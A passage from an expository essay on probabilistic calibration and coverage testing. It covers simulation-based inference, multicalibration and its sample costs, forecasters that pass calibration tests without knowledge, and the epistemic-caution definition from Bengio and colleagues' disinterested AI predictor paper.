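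Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) developed remedies including Bayesian neural networks and balancing, a training penalty that favours wider posteriors. Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) report in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* that neural posterior estimation is still often overconfident when simulations are scarce. They attribute this to overfitting, since a network can get a very good average score on its training simulations by being too certain about them. Their method trains the network for the worst case across all distributions close to the simulated data. On standard benchmarks, it improved coverage and narrowed the gap between scores on training data and new data.

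### The prior passes

A model can have perfect coverage by ignoring the data. If it always outputs the prior, its coverage is exact at every level. Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023) write out the proof in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*. Let θ be the true parameters, x the data, and R the region that holds a share L of the prior. The model ignores x, so R is the same in every case, and

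coverage = P(θ is in R) = ∫ p(θ) dθ over R = L

The first equality holds because the test draws θ from the prior and then x from the simulator, and the region doesn't depend on x, so averaging over x has no effect. The last equality is the definition of R. In the town, a forecaster who predicts the long-run distribution of temperatures every day has 95% intervals that contain the actual temperature on exactly 95% of days. This forecaster is like A, who always gave a 50% chance of rain.

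Zhao and colleagues proved a more general result about PIT histograms. Suppose temperature depends on air pressure and cloud cover, and a model uses only pressure but predicts the correct temperature distribution for each pressure. Its PIT values are uniform however much accuracy it loses by ignoring cloud cover, so the histogram would be flat even with unlimited data.

A model that ignores the data can still pass a coverage test with random reference points if those points don't depend on the data. Lemos and colleagues tested a model that always output its prior, with a standard deviation of 1, on data that determined the parameter to within about 0.014. The model passed the highest-density test, and it also passed TARP when the reference points didn't depend on the data. It failed TARP when they placed each reference point near the first observation, because the true value was then usually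 much closer to the reference point than the model's samples were.

A similar remedy lets simulation-based calibration detect a method that returns the prior, which many researchers had believed was impossible. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that the limitation comes from ranking only the parameters. It recommends also ranking the likelihood, which is how probable each parameter value makes the observed data. The true parameters usually explain the data better than random draws from the prior do, so if a method returns the prior, the true parameters' likelihood tends to rank too high and the histogram is not flat.

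### Coverage for a single observation

Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain the truth on all calm days and on 90% of stormy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Its expected coverage is 95%, but on stormy days its intervals miss the truth 10% of the time, twice the stated rate. Similarly, *GenSBI* (2026), which describes a software package for simulation-based inference, warns that simulation-based calibration and TARP can't guarantee a correct posterior for any specific observation.

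Laplante and colleagues propose a measure in which such errors don't cancel. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare actual with stated coverage for each observation before averaging the results. In the example, the measure is 0.036 instead of zero, and it is generally above zero for a model that outputs the prior. It is hard to estimate because an evaluator usually has only one outcome for each observation and can't see the actual coverage for that observation.

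The local coverage test of Zhao and colleagues deals with this by borrowing information from similar cases:

1. Compute the PIT of each test outcome.
2. Choose a level such as 0.1, and mark each case 1 if its PIT is below the level and 0 if not.
3. Train a regression model to predict the mark from the input x. Its prediction estimates how often outcomes fall below the model's 10% point for inputs like x.
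4. Repeat for many levels and average the squared gaps between the predictions and the levels.
5. Replace the PIT values with random numbers between 0 and 1, repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and see how often chance produces an average gap as large as the real one.

The model's predicted distribution at input x is correct exactly when, for every quantile level, the true share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile equals that level. Plotting the estimated shares against the levels shows whether the distribution is too narrow, too wide or biased for that input. Testing many inputs will produce some false alarms, so the evaluator should correct for the number of tests. The results also depend on how well the regression estimates the shares, and it has little data to work with where similar cases are rare.

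*Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) uses the same regression to correct forecasts. It reshapes the model's forecast at x using the estimated distribution of PIT values there. If outcomes for inputs similar to x fall below the model's 10th percentile a quarter of the time, the corrected forecast gives that range a probability of 25%.

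In nature, the true parameter has one fixed value, and even an exact posterior's 95% interval doesn't have 95% coverage at every possible value. In the earlier example with a prior variance and a noise variance of 1, the correct 95% interval contains the truth 99% of the time if the true value is 0, 78% if it is 2, and 41% if it is 3. Coverage averages 95% over the prior because values near 0 are much more common.

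In *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) used a version of neural ratio estimation to infer a parameter from simulations of how matter clusters in the universe. The parameter measures how far the universe's earliest fluctuations departed from a bell-curve pattern. They trained the method on simulations with many values of the parameter, then examined its posteriors on simulations in which the value was always zero. The method had passed the standard coverage tests, but when they gave it two statistical summaries of the data together, its posteriors were often too wide, and sometimes wider than with one summary alone.

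Even an exact posterior can have more than the stated coverage at a single parameter value, so excess coverage alone would not have proved an error. Stronger evidence came from Alokda and colleagues' comparison of the method with conventional inference on the same simulations, and from cases where extra information made the method's answers less precise. The tests had failed to detect underconfidence, whereas most earlier researchers had worried about overconfidence.

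### Accuracy measures to report beside coverage

A model can pass a coverage test while ignoring the data, so coverage tests need to be paired with a second measure on which such a model can't do well. Hermans and colleagues reported one such measure, the log posterior, which is the logarithm of the density that the model assigns to the true parameters. Its average over test cases is the log score with the sign reversed, so higher is better. This average rose with the number of simulations for most methods and benchmarks.

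The log posterior is hard to interpret alone because it changes with the units. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit lowers it by 0.59 for every model. Subtracting the log density of the prior removes this effect and gives the information gain:

information gain = average of [ln q(θ | x) − ln p(θ)]

Here q is the model's posterior and p is the prior. The gain equals the information the data contain about θ, minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's posterior from the exact one. A model that returns the prior has a gain of zero, and one that puts nearly all its probability on wrong answers can have a negative gain.

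For the afternoon temperature, suppose the long-run distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 °C.

| Model | Coverage of 95% interval | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (2 °C) | 95% | 0.92 |
| Right spread, centre 1 °C too high | 92% | 0.79 |
| Too wide (4 °C) | 99.99% | 0.60 |
| Too narrow (1 °C) | 67% | 0.11 |
| Long-run distribution every day | 95% | 0 |

Information gain distinguishes the first model from the last, which coverage can't do. Information gain can't replace coverage, though, because a gain of 0.60 could come from either a hedging model or a moderately overconfident one, and without the exact posterior an evaluator doesn't know that 0.92 was achievable.

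When a test problem is simple enough to sample from the exact posterior, researchers can use a classifier two-sample test, in which they train a classifier to tell the model's samples from exact ones and measure how well it does. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means the two sets don't overlap. When the data are informative, the test detects a model that returns the prior, but it doesn't show whether an inaccurate posterior is overconfident or conservative. Hermans and colleagues give an example in which an overconfident posterior and a conservative one both score 0.7, though only the overconfident one would lead a scientist to rule out plausible values.

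## Checking calibration within groups and spotting empty calibration

Forecaster A is calibrated across all days only because its errors of 0.3 on wet-looking and dry-looking days cancel out. Any calibration result for a whole dataset can hide errors like these. An evaluator can look for them by testing conditional calibration, which means checking calibration separately among cases that share some feature.

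### Errors that cancel

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital risk score that is right overall but too high for one group of patients and too low for another. Language models have similar problems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so a test with the right mix of tasks could make such a model look calibrated. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models trained mainly on English, such as LLaMA3, were calibrated only in English.

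Errors can cancel even within a single topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a predictor of whether a language model's answers were correct. They had already calibrated it separately for each topic. The table shows its results for computer security questions where it gave the answer a 70% to 80% probability of being correct.

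| Answers | Average stated probability | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Written reasoning considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| The other 53 answers | 76.4% | 90.6% |

### From right on average to right for every input

Calibration belongs to a series of increasingly strict demands.

| Demand | Condition | Who meets it in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average | The average forecast equals the base rate | A, B, C and D |
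| Right at each stated probability (calibration) | Among cases with forecast v, the event happens in a share v | A and B |
| Right at each stated probability within each named group | The same, among the members of each group | B always, A only for some groups |
| Right for every input | q(x) = p(x) | B |

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, show that being right on average is a weak requirement. If everyone in a group has a 50% chance of some event, a model that states 100% for half of them and 0% for the rest is right on average, even though every forecast is wrong. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes an intermediate requirement called multiaccuracy, under which forecasts must be right on average within each group, but each stated probability isn't checked separately.

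How much the third demand achieves depends on the choice of groups. A passes if the groups are weekdays and weekends and rain is equally common on both, but it fails if the groups are wet-looking and dry-looking days, because its forecast is off by 0.3 in each. The second split lets a calibration check detect A's grouping loss of 0.09, which now appears as a squared calibration error of 0.3² = 0.09.

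The third demand becomes the fourth when every possible input forms its own group. The model gives every case with input x the same forecast, q(x), and the event happens in a share p(x) of those cases. Calibration within that group therefore requires q(x) = p(x), which is full accuracy.

Requiring calibration within finer groups thus comes closer to requiring accuracy, but adding a group doesn't always improve a model. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, for a common family of correction methods, new groups can lower the Brier score only if they reveal errors that the existing groups don't, though even then an improvement isn't guaranteed.

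### Multicalibration and its correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration to prevent a form of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. A lender could assign every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These forecasts would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would turn away members who were very likely to repay.

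Calibration on every conceivable subset would require perfect forecasts, which no one can learn from a limited sample. Multicalibration instead requires calibration on a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. The collection can be very large, such as every group that a combination of four attributes can define. For a tolerance α, the condition is

|P(event | q(x) = v and x is in group g) − v| ≤ α for every group g and forecast v,

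with an exception for a small share of each group.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every case a forecast of 0.5, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals.
2. Pick a group and an interval, and find the group's members whose current forecasts lie in that interval. Skip them if there are too few.
3. Compare their average forecast with how often the event happened.
4. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift all their forecasts by the gap, keeping them between 0 and 1.
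5. Go through all groups and intervals again until none needs a correction.
6. Replace the forecasts in each interval with their average.

Suppose the groups in the town are "all days" and "wet-looking days". Every forecast starts at 0.5, which is correct for all days together. It rains on 80% of wet-looking days, so the algorithm raises those forecasts to 0.8. When it then checks the "all days" group, only dry-looking days still have a forecast of 0.5. It rains on 20% of those days, so the algorithm lowers their forecasts to 0.2. These two corrections turn A into B. If "wet-looking days" were the only group, the algorithm would never correct the forecasts for dry-looking days.

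Step 5 is necessary because a correction in one group can upset the calibration of another group that shares some of its members. The process still ends, because each correction brings the forecasts closer to the truth. Suppose a set of n cases has forecasts that are too low by δ on average. Raising them all by δ reduces the total squared distance from the truth by

Σ(p − q)² − Σ(p − q − δ)² = 2δ Σ(p − q) − nδ² = nδ².

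The average squared distance starts at 0.25 or less. If every correction shifts at least 1% of the cases by at least 0.05, each one reduces that average by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

Real data give only estimates of the gaps, and the sets to check depend on earlier corrections, so reusing the same data could fit the forecasts to chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with a technique from data privacy. The algorithm submits its current average for a set and receives a new estimate only if that average is clearly wrong.

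They also show that multicalibrating an existing model barely reduces its accuracy. The average squared distance from the truth rises by less than 6α, and if the forecasts change a lot, they become more accurate. But the result depends on the available inputs. If the lender's data record only which community people belong to, a model that gives all members of a community the same probability is still multicalibrated.

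Calibration within groups also differs from equal error rates, another common standard of fairness. In an example from the same paper, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are calibrated in both cities, but on days that stay dry, the first city's forecast is an 80% chance of rain and the second's is 20%. Equalizing those forecasts would reduce accuracy, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

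### The cost in data

The original algorithm requires a number of labelled cases proportional to log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding groups therefore requires little extra data, but halving the tolerance multiplies the number of cases required by about 45.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) converts earlier results to a common measure, the ECE of the worst group weighted by the group's size, and finds the best rate any method can achieve. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

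| Goal | Cases needed for an error of ε | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 1/ε² | 4 times as much |
| Multicalibration on a fixed number k of groups | 2^k/ε² | 4 times as much |
| Multicalibration when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks | 1/ε³ | 8 times as much |
| The same, with the original 2017 algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times as much |

Ordinary calibration takes little data because a model can achieve it by predicting the base rate for every case. With k groups, a model can predict the average outcome for each combination of group memberships, of which there are at most 2^k. This works for three groups but not for thirty, which can have about a billion combinations. The proof that the data required must grow as 1/ε³ constructs groups for which any multicalibrated model must also be close to the true probabilities, so the extra data are needed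 to make the predictions accurate.

Okoroafor considers collections too large to list, such as all small decision trees. A learner can still reach the 1/ε³ rate by searching the collection with a standard optimization routine, though the resources required also grow with the collection's complexity. But for some collections, measuring the multicalibration error of someone else's model is computationally harder than training a new multicalibrated model. A regulator may therefore be unable to certify a model on every group in a rich collection and have to name the groups it cares about instead.

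### Testing many groups at once

Chance is still a problem when the groups are named. An evaluator who tests 50 groups with ten bins each makes 500 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 25 of them will look significant even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) use a measure that needs no bins. They sort a group's cases by forecast and find the unbroken run of cases in which the total of the outcomes differs most from the total of the forecasts. They divide this difference by the number of cases in the group, and then by the standard deviation that chance would give the group's average outcome. The multicalibration error is the largest result for any group. A calibrated model averages about 1.6 on a single large group, so a value of 2 is unremarkable, while 20 is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. With many groups, the largest value will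 be somewhat higher by chance. As with a p-value, the evaluator should also report the size of the error, which here is the figure before dividing by the standard deviation.

### Multicalibration in use

Tax and colleagues argue that companies were slow to adopt multicalibration because they had to define the groups by hand, the methods took too long on large datasets, and corrections sometimes made predictions worse. MCGrad, their method at Meta, needs only a list of features from users, such as age and country. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's current forecast to find combinations where the forecasts are wrong. It then repeats the process with the corrected forecasts and stops when the log score on separate data no longer improves. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Convergence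 of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that the corrections shrink over the rounds, and confirm in experiments that early stopping is necessary.

Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live experiments, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling recalibrates a model by fitting an S-shaped curve to its scores. On another platform with more than 120 models, MCGrad improved the log score for 88.7% of them and ECE for 86.0%.

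Fedorova and colleagues applied multicalibration to the language model Qwen3-8B. They grouped its answers by topic and by features of its written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Another language model labelled these features. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions from four benchmarks.

| Groups used for calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
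|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one correction for all answers) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%. The reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, although the method had no information about topics, which suggests that errors follow similar patterns across subjects. The method only requires features of the written reasoning to correlate with errors, so the reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. The method also needs labelled answers to the kind of questions users will ask, and each predictor worked best on the benchmark used to calibrate it.

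### Calibration without knowledge

Forecaster A needs to know only the base rate to be calibrated. Work from the 1980s and 1990s showed that a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing even less.

Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian must expect to be well calibrated. A coherent Bayesian holds beliefs that obey the rules of probability and updates them with Bayes' rule. Dawid called the implications for the theory of coherence "destructive". Such a forecaster is certain of being well calibrated in the long run, but whether that happens depends on the actual outcomes as well as on the forecaster's beliefs.

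Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that a forecaster's expectation of being calibrated depends on feedback. Suppose a forecaster thinks it either always rains in a town or never does, with equal probability, and never learns the outcomes. The forecaster says 50% every day while knowing that it will rain on either 0% or 100% of the days.

Oakes (1985) proved that no prior guarantees calibration on every sequence of outcomes. Any fixed forecasting rule is miscalibrated if it rains whenever the rule gives a probability below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise, because every forecast is then off by at least 0.5.

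*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that randomizing solves this problem. It treats forecasting as a game against "Nature", an opponent who picks the weather. Later work often lets Nature see everything the forecaster does except the random draws (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*). The forecaster can still make the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as desired in the long run.

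Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, give a short proof:

1. Restrict the forecasts to a grid, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, and let the forecaster's loss be the calibration loss after a fixed number of days.
2. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any probabilities it uses to pick the weather. The forecaster could then work out the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest grid value. Over many days, the calibration loss would be small.
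3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a forecaster who can keep the loss small against every announced strategy also has a single randomized strategy that keeps it small without any announcement.

The strategy in step 3 requires no knowledge of the weather. Foster and Hart note that some procedures of this kind are extremely simple. One such procedure finds two neighbouring forecasts, such as 40% and 50%, where it has rained on more than 40% of the days with the lower forecast and on less than 50% of the days with the higher one. It then picks between them at random, with probabilities based on the size of the past errors. Rain tomorrow makes the record worse if the procedure picked 40% and better if it picked 50%, and a dry day does the reverse. On average, the two effects nearly cancel.

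### What this means for tests

Checking more patterns seems like a way to catch empty calibration. In an example from Foster and Vohra's survey, the weather repeats two dry days and two wet days forever, and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts match the frequency of rain on odd days and on even days. But it always rains after two dry days, so checking those days separately shows that the forecasts are miscalibrated.

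A forecaster who knows which patterns an evaluator will check can prepare for them. The survey describes a proof by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that, for any list of such checks, even an infinite one, some randomized procedure passes them all on every sequence. Sandroni later extended this to any test that finishes after a fixed number of days and rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) proves a similar result for any statistical test framed as a betting strategy against the forecasts.

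These theorems apply to forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. A fixed model tested on new cases gets no such feedback, so it can't adjust later forecasts to offset earlier errors. It can still pass an overall calibration test by predicting the base rate for every case. A deployed system that keeps recalibrating on recent outcomes is closer to the forecasters in the theorems, so good calibration is weaker evidence of skill for that system than for a fixed model.

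Comparing forecasters helps in both situations. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which calibration procedures can't reduce to zero when the weather is partly random. The survey adds that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone, because the evaluator doesn't know the best achievable score. It also describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given the others' forecasts. In the town, it rains on 80% of the days when A says 50% and B says 80%, so A fails and B passes. An evaluator with a second model can use that model's forecasts to define groups in the same way.

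A forecaster can also become better calibrated without giving up knowledge. Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster replaces each forecast with how often it has rained after that same forecast in the past, the Brier score falls in the long run by the full calibration loss of the original forecasts. This holds for any sequence of weather.

### Is sharpness enough?

The standard response to empty calibration is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration, as Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2007. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. For yes-or-no events, forecasts are sharper when they are closer to 0 or 1.

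For perfectly calibrated forecasts of such events, the principle agrees exactly with the Brier score. Perfect calibration means that the event happens in a fraction q of the cases with forecast q, so the average Brier score is the average of q(1 − q), which falls as the forecasts become sharper. The principle therefore correctly ranks B above A.

With limited data, an evaluator can't confirm perfect calibration, so applying the principle favours slightly overconfident models. A forecaster who states 0.85 and 0.15 in the town is sharper than B but has a worse Brier score, 0.1625 against 0.16. After 100 days, the expected value of Spiegelhalter's test statistic for this forecaster is only 1.4, so the test will usually miss the error. An evaluator who then chooses the sharper forecaster will pick the worse one.

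Judging forecasts by sharpness can also favor coverage errors that cancel out across groups. Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C on calm days and 4 °C on stormy days, and the two are equally common. Correct 95% intervals have an average width of 9.8 °C. A forecaster can keep the overall coverage at 95% and reduce the average width to 9.3 °C by covering 98.4% of outcomes on calm days and only 91.6% on stormy ones. Someone who checks only overall coverage and width would prefer these intervals, but a local coverage test would show that they are too wide on calm days and too narrow on stormy ones.

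A perfectly calibrated forecaster that is sharper than another isn't necessarily better for every user. Suppose forecaster F has different instruments, is always calibrated, and gives a probability of 0 on 20% of days, 1 on another 20% and 0.5 on the rest.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average loss, umbrella | Average loss, party |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

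F is sharper and helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella, but party organizers do better with B. The principle rules out A as long as a better calibrated forecaster is available for comparison. A proper score is still the safer way to choose between real models.

### The expert who knows something else

Simeone specifies that acting on a calibrated forecast is the best policy only for someone who sees nothing but the forecast. On a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman points out that organizations often keep a human expert involved because they expect the expert to know more than the model. For example, a doctor may learn details by talking to a patient or notice the patient's mood. Hullman cites work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showing that a calibrated model may not give such an expert enough information to find the best policy.

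For example, the organizer of the town's outdoor market cancels if the chance of rain is above 0.7, and B's forecast is 0.8. But the organizer's barometer reads high, which usually means dry weather. That reading may add information that lowers the chance of rain to 0.6, or it may only repeat what B's readings already showed.

| What the high reading means | Chance of rain | Expected loss from cancelling | Expected loss from going ahead |
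|---|---|---|---|
| New information | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Nothing new | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The organizer should overrule B in the first case and follow it in the second. B is perfectly calibrated in both, so the organizer can't use its calibration to decide whether to follow it. *Calibration and the Expert Problem*, a paper on how to use an expert's probability for a single event, suggests more generally that calibration can't usefully be defined independently of the decision maker.

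To settle it, the organizer needs to know how often it rained on past days when B forecast 0.8 and the barometer was high. This is again calibration within a group, here defined by the expert's information. A doctor's impressions rarely appear in the data, but a hospital could ask doctors to record their own estimates before they see the model's. It could then check whether, among patients with the same model forecast, those the doctors considered at higher risk had worse outcomes.

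## Deciding what a model should say when it lacks evidence

The market organizer and the doctor can both add their own evidence to a model's forecast. Often nobody has more evidence, and the model still has to produce a forecast when an instrument has failed, a question is unlike any in its training data, or a hospital has only two operations on record. The usual advice is to fall back on the prior. Bayes' rule supports this when the prior fits the case, but the prior can be a dangerous default if the event is rare and missing it does great harm.

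### Weak evidence in Bayes' rule

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | event) / P(evidence | no event)

Evidence that is equally likely whether or not an event happens leaves the prior unchanged. If forecaster B's instruments fail on a random morning, the right forecast is 0.5, the same as A's. If the instruments work but report the wrong kind of day 30% of the time, a "wet-looking" report justifies a forecast of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. As the instruments get worse, B's forecast after a "wet-looking" report should move from 0.8 towards 0.5.

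Counts show how far a forecast should move. Suppose that the complication rate for some operation varies between hospitals and follows a Beta(2, 18) distribution. The mean rate is 10%, and 95% of hospitals have rates between about 1% and 26%. If a new hospital has k complications in its first n operations, Bayes' rule gives a Beta(2 + k, 18 + n − k) distribution for its rate, with mean

(2 + k) / (20 + n) = 20/(20 + n) × 10% + n/(20 + n) × k/n

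This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, in which the prior counts for as much as 20 operations.

| Complications | Observed rate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| No operations yet | – | 10% |
| 2 in 2 | 100% | 18% |
| 10 in 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 200 in 400 | 50% | 48% |

Statisticians call this pull towards the prior "shrinkage". It makes the forecasts calibrated: among all hospitals whose first two operations both have complications, 18% of third operations do too. Someone who forecasts a 100% chance of complications for these hospitals gets an infinite log score the first time a third operation goes well.

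Shrinkage also brings the estimates closer to the truth. The average squared error is 0.0857/n for the observed rate and 0.0043 × 20/(20 + n) for the posterior mean.

| Operations | Error of the observed rate | Error of the prior mean | Error of the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0429 | 0.0043 | 0.0039 |
| 20 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0021 |
| 400 | 0.0002 | 0.0043 | 0.0002 |

When a hospital has performed only two operations, an estimate based on the prior alone has a tenth of the error of one based on the hospital's record alone. After 400 operations, the prior hardly affects an estimate that combines the two.

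A forecaster who distrusts every prior can state a range instead. Simeone gives a formula for a margin around the observed frequencies that holds whatever the true probabilities are. For a yes-or-no event and 95% confidence, the margin is √(2.19/n), where n is the number of observations. With 200 complications in 400 operations, the range runs from 43% to 57%. With 2 complications in 2 operations, the margin is larger than 1, so the range runs from 0% to 100%. Any narrower statement about the new hospital has to use information about other hospitals, which the prior supplies.

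### Three meanings of "conservative"

Researchers often say that a model with little evidence should be conservative, but they use the word for different properties.

In simulation-based inference, Delaunoy calls a method conservative if its regions contain the true value at least as often as stated. A method that always returns the prior has exactly the stated coverage, so it meets this standard. Whether a method is conservative can depend on the scale used for the parameter, because the region with the highest density changes when the scale is stretched unevenly. In Delaunoy's example, the 95% region for a parameter runs from −1.95 to 1.95. For the exponential of the same parameter, it runs from 0.03 to 5.23, whereas converting the original endpoints would give 0.14 and 7.02. Because the regions differ, a method can be conservative on one scale and overconfident on another. Delaunoy recommends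 choosing a scale on which experts in the field would regard a flat distribution as uncertain.

"Conservative" can also describe a forecast that is closer to the prior than the evidence warrants. Forecaster D, who states 0.65 when the truth is 0.8 and the base rate is 0.5, is conservative in this sense. An analyst who gives the hospital prior the weight of 200 operations instead of 20 is also conservative, and would state 37% instead of 48% for the hospital with 200 complications in 400 operations.

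"Conservative" may instead mean avoiding near-certainty unless the evidence supports it. This can differ a lot from staying close to the prior, because a prior of 0.001 is already a nearly certain "no".

### Epistemic caution

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) precisely define this avoidance of unsupported certainty, which they call epistemic caution. They work mainly at LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI designed to be safe. They propose a system that estimates the probability that statements are true without pursuing goals of its own. Its estimates are meant to match the posterior given a broad prior and a fixed dataset.

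Let Q be the probability that the predictor states and P the posterior probability. For a chosen level ρ between 0 and 1, the predictor fails on a question if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ.

At ρ = 0.1, a model fails if it states a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or a probability below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10.

| Stated | Posterior | Failure at ρ = 0.1? |
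|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | No |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.93 | 0.30 | No, but it is one at ρ = 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | No, and not at any other level |

A predictor is ρ-cautious if the share of questions it fails in use tends to zero as training continues. It is epistemically cautious if it is ρ-cautious for every ρ. An evaluator can test a finished predictor by checking whether its share of failures is below some limit ε.

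Algebra shows that an overconfident answer fails at some level ρ exactly when its stated doubt is less than half the doubt in the posterior. C states 0.95 when the right figure is 0.80, so its stated doubt is 5% when it should be 20%, and it fails at every level between 0.10 and 0.20. A forecaster who states 0.85 instead is slightly overconfident but never fails. D never fails either, nor does anyone who answers 0.5 to every question, so epistemic caution, like calibration, is possible without any knowledge.

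Bengio and colleagues prove that their predictor becomes cautious, given one assumption. They assume that its answers converge to the posterior on the questions it meets in use: there is a margin δ that shrinks to zero during training, and the share of questions with an error larger than δ also shrinks to zero. The proof then takes three steps:

1. On any question where the predictor fails, Q and P differ by more than ρ/2. At ρ = 0.1, for example, they lie on opposite sides of the gap between 0.90 and 0.95.
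2. The failures are therefore all among the questions with an error larger than ρ/2.
3. Once δ has fallen below ρ/2, all of those questions have errors larger than δ. By assumption, their share tends to zero, so the share of failures does too.

The result follows directly from the assumption, and the same argument shows that hedging becomes rare, since an answer below 0.90 when the posterior is above 0.95 also has an error larger than 0.05. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect a partly trained predictor to err on the side of caution. The paper doesn't test the important question of whether a real system would converge in this way.

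Bengio and colleagues caution that the guarantee is about shares of questions, so after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on rare ones. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions, and they suggest extra safety margins where errors could be dangerous. They also note that the definition covers only stated probabilities, so a predictor that has worked something out internally without revealing it can still count as cautious. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, notes that the wider safety argument covers harms that would take many coordinated errors, not isolated honest mistakes. A single overconfident answer can also do damage.

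The posterior can also be wrong. In a teaching example from Delaunoy, a feather takes 4.68, 6.97 and 9.69 seconds to fall 3, 5 and 7 metres. Fitting a model without air resistance to these times gives a posterior for gravitational acceleration of roughly 0.14 to 0.25 metres per second squared. The true value is 9.8, which the prior allowed. A test of the fitted model against the three measurements gave a p-value of 0.47, so it did not detect the error. A predictor that reported this posterior faithfully would be epistemically cautious but badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring at least one of the models under consideration to be correct. They defend this requirement by allowing any model that someone could write down in words, mathematics or computer code.

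They also count caution as part of accuracy, defining an accurate predictor as one that approaches the posterior, interprets questions as intended and is epistemically cautious. This is reasonable for a predictor that has converged, since being close to the posterior then makes it cautious too. An evaluator of a finished model has more reason to measure the two separately, because C and D are equally far from the truth but only C fails on caution. Closeness to the posterior is accuracy in the ordinary sense only if the posterior is close to the true conditional distribution, which it wasn't for the feather.

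### Overconfidence against hedging

People who prefer caution usually argue that overconfidence does more harm than hedging. Hermans and colleagues made this claim about posteriors that are too narrow. Delaunoy bases it on Karl Popper's view that scientists can refute theories but never verify them, which makes rejecting a true theory worse than failing to reject a false one. The argument is strong for research that can wait, because more data may still refute the false theory later, whereas scientists may never return to a true one they have rejected.

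The difference is smaller if rejections are easy to reverse, because scientists then lose less from a wrong one. Delaunoy proposes that scientists who rely on approximate methods should call a theory improbable rather than refuted, and reconsider it if the approximation turns out to be poor.

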